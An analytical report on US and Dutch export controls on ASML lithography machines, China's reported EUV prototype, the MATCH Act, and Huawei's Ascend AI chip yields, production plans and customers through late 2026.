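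These rules left ASML with a large Chinese business. It earned €27 billion in China over three years, between 26% and 36% of its revenue, according to figures from the Dutch broadcaster NOS in NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reported that ASML expects China's share to be about 20% in 2026.

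Chinese factories are still buying from ASML, and most of the fall in China's share of its sales probably comes from growth elsewhere. Demand for AI chips raised ASML's total sales to a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If every quarter of the year matched that one, China's 20% share would come to about €9.4 billion, slightly more than the average of the previous three years, though the actual total may be lower.

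### The prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, completing it in early 2025. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

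The prototype is crude and fills nearly an entire factory floor. After failing to match the size of ASML's machines, the engineers built a much bigger one to get more power. Its main weakness is the optics, because the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. They salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk.

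The government runs the project, but Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on it. Four people familiar with Huawei's operations told Reuters that the company takes part at every stage, from chip design and factory equipment to the finished phone. Staff on its chip teams often sleep at their workplaces during the week, and Huawei keeps the teams apart so that few people know the whole plan.

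The evidence behind these claims varies a lot.

| Claim | Basis in Reuters' story |
|---|---|
| The prototype exists, produces EUV light and has made no chips | Two people with knowledge of the project |
| The official target is 2028 | The same two people |
| Huawei coordinates the effort | The same two people and a third source |
| An institute in Changchun got the light into the optical system | One person |
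| The prototype contains restricted Nikon and Canon parts | One of the two people and another source |
| Recruits work under false names | One person, with independent confirmation of the fake identity cards from another |
| Signing bonuses start at 3 million to 5 million yuan | Government policy documents |
| A former ASML scientist's team filed eight EUV light-source patents in 18 months | Patent filings |
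| Auctions in China sold old ASML equipment as late as October 2025 | Listings on Alibaba's auction site |

The documents show that China recruits chip experts from abroad, works on EUV light sources and has a market in used ASML machines. They do not show that the prototype exists. Reuters relied on two people for that claim, and they may not be independent of each other. Still, they volunteered that the prototype had poor optics and had produced no chips, and that insiders doubted the official deadline. People trying to exaggerate China's progress would have had little reason to mention any of this.

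The patents are not evidence about the Shenzhen machine. Lin Nan, who leads the team behind them, worked on light sources at ASML before moving to a state institute in Shanghai. Reuters named Lin as one of the experts China had recruited. Asia Times later examined Lin's career and found no public evidence of a move to Shenzhen or a formal link to Huawei's EUV programme.

ASML told Reuters that it made sense for companies to want to copy its technology but that doing so was "no small feat". Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years". Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond, and Zeiss declined to comment. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, thought the project was technically feasible and that only the timing was in doubt. He would count it as meaningful progress if the light source had enough power,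 ran reliably and did not cause too much contamination, but Reuters' sources said only that it worked.

China's best-known reply was a commentary in Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party. It attacked Reuters for relying on unnamed sources but, as Asia Times noted, did not deny that the laboratory existed. The lack of a denial is weak evidence at best that the laboratory exists, because a state-aligned paper might not want to deny a flattering story even if it were false.

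Chinese media had already reported some of this story in March 2025, when they said Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen, with optics from the same Changchun institute. If those reports relied on different sources from Reuters', they make its account more likely to be true. But they could have started a rumour that later reached Reuters' sources.

### Could China do in five years what took ASML eighteen?

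ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that the first commercial chips came in 2019, after billions of euros of research. China's official target allows three years from prototype to working chips, and the insiders estimate five. These timelines aren't directly comparable with ASML's, because making a working chip is much easier than building a machine that a foundry can run profitably all day, as ASML had to. China will also need such a machine if it wants EUV to add much to its supply of AI chips.

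China has the advantage of knowing that the design works, and it can learn from former ASML staff and take apart real components. But it has to replace Zeiss and the other specialist suppliers that ASML could work with openly for all those years, or get around the export controls to buy from them.

Published research suggests that China's EUV light sources are still far behind ASML's. Lin's team reported turning 3.42% of its laser energy into usable EUV light, against a commercial standard of 5.5%, according to Asia Times. Its laser was about as powerful as those that clinics use to remove tattoos. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology reportedly reached about 100 watts of EUV light with a different method, while ASML's sources can deliver close to 600. With the same optics, a 100-watt machine would need about six times as long for each exposure. Analysts doubt that the Harbin method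 can reach much higher power. The Shenzhen prototype may use a better source than either, but its power is not public.

### What came out in 2026

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, nor any component specially designed for one. It argued that nobody could secretly move and run a 180-tonne machine that needs constant servicing. American officials accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment but declined to show Bloomberg any evidence. Gore-Langton noted that Washington had voiced such suspicions before without producing evidence.

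ASML's denial is consistent with Reuters' story, because the company spoke about its own shipments while Reuters' sources described salvage and resale by others. American intelligence might have seen signs of the Shenzhen prototype and mistaken it for an ASML machine, though this is speculation. If a complete ASML machine had reached China, Reuters' account of a crude home-built one would need to be re-examined. Nothing made public in 2026 appears to settle whether the prototype works as Reuters described.

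A July report on DUV may matter more over the next few years. A state-backed company in Shanghai has begun manufacturing immersion DUV machines, according to two people cited in The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. With repeated exposures, such machines could print advanced chips without EUV, and they would make Chinese foundries less dependent on ASML. But their usefulness depends on how accurately they line up successive patterns and how many wafers they print per hour, and the start of production doesn't show that they can match ASML's machines on either.

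### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* that it would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. For ASML, the act would mainly restrict sales of immersion DUV machines to China and maintenance of those already there.

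The bill's sponsors, who come from both parties, presented it as a way to level the playing field for American technology, because American toolmakers lose business when foreign competitors can sell what they can't. The security argument is also strong, because China makes its advanced chips on immersion machines and a ban on EUV alone leaves that production running. Senator Elizabeth Warren put the argument as "don't send equipment to make those chips to China". Restricting maintenance would also affect machines that ASML has already delivered, which a ban on new sales can't do.

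ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the law would speed up China's development of competing tools, according to a Reuters report cited in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang wrote for Global Times, which had objected to Reuters' use of anonymous sources ten months earlier but used this report, which named its source.

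Dassen has an obvious commercial interest. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. China was also building its own machines while ASML was still selling there, so continued sales would not have prevented the competition. He could still be right about how quickly that competition develops, since a Chinese foundry that can't buy from ASML has more reason to put up with a worse domestic machine. Reuters' three sources on the EUV project said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years, but the Global Times commentary argued that they had only spurred innovation. Both effects are possible, and the slowdown matters more while Chinese machines remain much worse.

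The Dutch government objects mainly to the US deciding for it. In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the Dutch wanted to stop the bill from passing. The next day the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate to it and that ASML might not be able to do any business in China.

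Sjoerdsma also objected that the bill covers technology that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). This is a good argument for narrowing the bill, but not for exempting immersion machines, on which China's AI chips depend. If the bill becomes law, the Dutch government plans both to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU, according to another Reuters report, relayed in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026).

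The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, raised concerns about the proposed US curbs after a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, and the headline of The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) gives the EU's position as "agreed not imposed". On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill extremely unwise and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later that month, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). Two days later he announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

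The appeal came late in the push to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding it and two other chip bills. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) described Scott's approval as the last one needed. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), more cautiously called it a significant endorsement. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

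Negotiators also seem to have softened the maintenance provision. Faisal reported that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the earlier version would have banned the work. This detail comes from a small technology site and needs to be checked against the final text. If it is right, ASML could help Chinese factories keep some of their machines running, but Washington would decide which ones, and the Dutch objection would still apply.

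## How many AI chips can Huawei and SMIC make?

Without EUV machines, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC gets fewer good dies from each wafer. The number of AI chips Huawei can sell depends on that yield, on dies from other sources, and on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Most of the published numbers come from unnamed people.

Huawei calls its AI chips Ascend. According to an April 2025 Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the Ascend 910C combines two older 910B processors in one package, with twice the computing power and memory of a single 910B. This gave Huawei a faster chip without a better manufacturing process, but each 910C uses twice as much silicon as a 910B.

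Reuters' sources said the 910C performed about as well as Nvidia's H100, which the United States banned from sale in China in 2022. *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, by Tsai and Li, gives a lower estimate of 60% of the H100's performance in inference. Both can be right if Reuters' sources were referring to the chip's specifications, because chips rarely reach their peak speed on real work.

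### What a yield of 20% means

Reuters first reported plans to mass-produce the 910C in November 2024. Potkin's *Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025* cited two people who said that Huawei had sent out samples, was taking orders and would start mass production in the first quarter of 2025. One source briefed on the results put the 910C's yield at about 20% on N+2, SMIC's 7nm process. The older 910B had a yield of about 50%, which had forced Huawei to cut its production targets and delay orders. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had ordered more than 100,000 910Bs in 2024 but had received fewer than 30,000 by July.

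The April 2025 exclusive fits this schedule. Two people said Huawei would begin mass shipments of the 910C as early as May and had already delivered some. Reuters could not establish which companies would make most of the chips.

In February 2025, the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40%. According to Tsai and Li's account of that report, Huawei was aiming for 60%, and its Ascend production line had become profitable for the first time. Potkin had written that advanced chips need a yield of more than 70% to be commercially viable. That threshold seems too strict for Huawei, whose Chinese customers can't buy Nvidia's best chips and may accept higher prices.

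It is unclear whether either figure refers to dies or finished chips. Reuters defined yield as the share of chips that come off the manufacturing line fully functional, which suggests finished chips but could also describe dies. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) took the 20% to mean the share of good chips on a wafer. Tsai and Li describe the Financial Times' figure only as a "manufacturing yield".

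The 910B's yield may help explain the 910C's. If half of 910B dies work and Huawei pairs them without testing them first, both dies will work in only a quarter of the pairs. Further losses in packaging could bring that down to 20%. However, chipmakers usually test dies before packaging them, and the 910C's dies may have had to meet stricter requirements.

As an illustration, take a wafer with 60 candidate dies and ignore any losses that the yield figure doesn't cover.

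| What the yield measures | 910Cs per wafer at 20% | 910Cs per wafer at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Working dies, with only good ones paired | 6, from 12 good dies | 12, from 24 good dies |
| Working 910Cs, from 30 pairs of untested dies | 6 | 12 |
| Working 910Cs, from 15 pairs of good dies (half the dies on the wafer work) | 3 | 6 |

Doubling the yield doubles output, however yield is defined. But if Reuters' source was counting finished chips and the Financial Times' sources were counting dies, the different definitions could explain some or all of the apparent improvement.

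Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs in 2025, according to the Financial Times. If SMIC made all the dies, that would take about 16,700 wafers at six 910Cs per wafer, or about 8,300 at twelve.

### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

SMIC did not make all the dies. In autumn 2024 TSMC told the US Commerce Department that one of its chips had been found in a Huawei 910B. Suppliers need an American licence to ship to Huawei, and TSMC says it has not supplied the company since mid-September 2020. The department began investigating work that TSMC had done for Sophgo, a Chinese company. In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers.

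Two of the sources for the April 2025 exclusive said at least some 910Cs contained dies TSMC had made for Sophgo. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American research institute RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching the design Sophgo ordered. TSMC said it complied with regulations, and Sophgo did not immediately respond. The investigation was still open then, and Reuters did not mention a penalty in the story.

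According to the Financial Times, Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in 2025, which would take 500,000 working dies. If all three million of TSMC's dies worked and reached Huawei, they could have supplied that plan almost six times over. But Heim's figure covers the dies TSMC made, and the number that reached Huawei may be much lower.

Huawei's shipments are therefore a poor measure of SMIC's output. A rise in shipments could mean that SMIC was making more good dies or that Huawei was using up a stockpile of TSMC dies. Once such a stockpile ran out, shipments could stall even while SMIC was improving. Accounts of Huawei's progress often miss this. Tsai and Li, for example, write that TSMC stopped making Huawei's AI chips in 2020 and that production then moved to SMIC, but they don't mention Sophgo.

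In November 2026 the United States made this route harder to use. Foundries must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls under export controls. A new rule gives foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Plans and orders in 2026

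Huawei's current generation of AI chips is the Ascend 950. Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of one version, the 950PR, in 2026, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba show keen interest in Huawei’s new AI chip, sources say* (2026), TimesLIVE's copy of a Reuters exclusive from March.

| Year | Ascend chips | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs | Financial Times, in Tsai and Li |
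| 2025 (planned) | 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs | Financial Times, in Tsai and Li |
| 2026 (planned) | about 750,000 950PRs | two people cited by Reuters, in TimesLIVE |

The last two rows are plans, and Huawei had cut its targets for the 910B before. Reuters' sources expected mass production of the 750,000 chips planned for 2026 to start in April, with full shipments in the second half of the year. Huawei would therefore have to ship most of them in about six months, leaving little time to make up for a delay. The 2026 figure leaves out other Ascend chips, including the 950DT, a version with faster and larger memory.

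The March exclusive was mainly about customers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Huawei's New AI Chip Finds Favor with ByteDance, Alibaba*, drawing on the same story, reports that big private companies had been reluctant to buy the 910C in large quantities despite a government campaign for domestic chips. The 950PR responded faster and was more compatible with CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. After successful tests, ByteDance and the internet company Alibaba planned to place orders.

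Demand rose further in April, when the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek released V4, a model that runs on Huawei's chips. Three people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were approaching Huawei about new orders (*China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch*, 2026). The three companies had ordered hundreds of thousands of chips before the release, Liu reported in *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*. Orders on that scale could fill a large part of the year's planned 950PR production.

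By September Huawei was openly short of chips. Peddie (2026) describes a "candid admission that supply cannot keep up" at the company's annual conference in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Bloomberg reported that Huawei had also recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, in a story The Straits Times carried as *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

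Huawei's revenue forecast offers a rough check on the plan. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times' sources, cited in Wu's *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) gives the 950PR's price as 50,000 to 70,000 yuan. At those prices, 750,000 chips would bring in 37.5 billion to 52.5 billion yuan (roughly $5 billion to $8 billion). That fits within the $12 billion forecast and leaves room for other Ascend products, but it can't confirm the plan. Huawei may well have based the forecast on the same plan, and higher prices can raise revenue without higher output.

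Memory could limit production even if SMIC's yields improve. American export controls have cut Huawei off from the latest AI memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The 950 series is the first to use memory that Huawei designs itself, but the company has said little about how that memory is produced. Dear Hueman, a small AI news site citing Reuters' sources, describes a cheaper 950PR with ordinary memory and a more expensive one with high-bandwidth memory. If that is right, Huawei can sell some of its processors without using high-bandwidth memory, which is scarcer.

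### Fast clusters and scarce chips

Huawei's announcements are often about the size of its clusters, which is weak evidence of how many chips it can make. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report from the September conference, quotes Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, as saying the company's largest linked systems can support up to one million processors. One system of that size would use more chips than all the 950PRs Huawei planned to ship in 2026.

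Wang also said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, smaller systems that link many chips, to over 370 customers. But he did not say how many chips a supernode can hold or give a breakdown of the shipments, so the figure can't be converted into a number of chips.

Linking more chips can make up for the weakness of each one if the chips exchange data fast enough. Huawei has designed a family of chips around its own connection technology, UnifiedBus, to do this. A cluster of Huawei chips can therefore compete with a smaller Nvidia cluster even when each Huawei chip is slower. But the larger cluster needs more dies and memory to do the same work, and Huawei is short of both.

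Comparisons of single chips can also mislead. Dear Hueman relays a claim that the 950PR has 2.87 times the performance of the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export limits. Huawei's output looks small next to Nvidia's total sales. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) equates 750 H100s with about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At that rate, the planned 750,000 chips would equal about 330,000 B200s if each 950PR matched an H100, as Reuters' sources said the 910C did. That is about a tenth of the 3.4 million chips in the Nvidia racks that Epoch AI counted as sold by the end of 2025.

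The next generation should narrow the gap per chip. Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), in the Russian computing magazine Открытые системы, reports that the 960DT, meant for training and generating answers, is three quarters ahead of the earlier plan. Huawei says each 960 is about twice as good as its predecessor. The Ascend 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

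### Inference on Huawei, training on Nvidia

Chinese labs use Huawei's chips mostly to run models. Bloomberg reported in September that DeepSeek and other leading developers still relied largely on Nvidia for training and used more domestic chips for inference. DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

Training is harder on the hardware because many chips have to work on one model for a long time and constantly exchange results. Huawei has made some progress with the later stages of training. According to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026), researchers from Huawei and three Shenzhen institutes used at least 1,000 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. The researchers updated all of the model's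 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

This claim comes from a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in promoting a local company. Even if the post is accurate, the project does not show that Huawei's chips can handle pre-training, the initial stage of training a model.

DeepSeek is also helping shape the design of Huawei's future chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. This could make the chips better for training in particular, because a developer that trains large models knows where current chips fall short.

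### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips located in other countries. KIberblick, citing The Information, reports that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in developing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. A US Commerce Department rule restricting such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026.

Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of a US measure of total processing power, which KIberblick puts at about 750 H100s, a small number for a company training large models. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia,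 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt.

The rule gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. After Washington told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge, told Reuters that Huawei's 910C would become the "hardware of choice" for Chinese developers. But in late 2026 Huawei could not fill the orders it already had, so the new rule will probably leave Chinese labs with less computing power in the short term.

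Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but the interval could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story. Moonshot therefore seems to doubt that it could easily buy enough Huawei chips to replace what it rents.

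The story also reports that another Chinese lab, Z.ai, had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and that the new restrictions could push the model into 2027. One person said that American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, had also delayed the release.

### Did the controls hold China back or build its industry?

The argument that American export controls have held China back rests mainly on the shortage of chips. By mid-2024 ByteDance had received less than a third of the 910Bs it ordered, and two years later Huawei still couldn't meet demand. Potkin's source attributed the 910C's low yield to SMIC's lack of advanced lithography equipment and said Huawei knew of no short-term solution. The controls have also made memory scarce. Leading Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia's chips.

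There is also good evidence that the controls have helped Huawei's business. Limits on Nvidia removed Huawei's strongest competitor from much of the Chinese market, which gave Huawei revenue to develop better chips and gave developers a reason to adapt their software. Huawei has since begun designing its own memory and brought the 960DT forward by nine months. Still, China was already trying to become self-sufficient in advanced chips, so some of this would probably have happened without the controls. Huawei also won over ByteDance and Alibaba with the 950PR partly because it was better than the 910C, which they had been slow to adopt even with Nvidia's sales restricted.

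Limits on Nvidia's sales increase demand for Huawei's chips, while limits on manufacturing equipment and memory restrict how many Huawei can make. So far the limits on supply seem to have mattered more, because Huawei has had more orders than chips. This could change if SMIC's yields keep rising and Huawei can make enough memory.

The quality of Chinese models is a poor test of either argument. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut the chip controls by letting Chinese developers build on their American rivals' work. A Chinese model's strength may therefore come as much from American models as from Chinese chips. Labs can also make better use of the chips they have. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three to four times its size.

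The 90-day period for existing data centres ends on 17 February 2027, in the same quarter that Huawei plans to launch the 960DT. Labs that lose their rented Nvidia chips could then turn to the 960DT, which is meant for training, but only if Huawei can make enough. Reuters' report on Wang's speech gives launch dates but no production figures.
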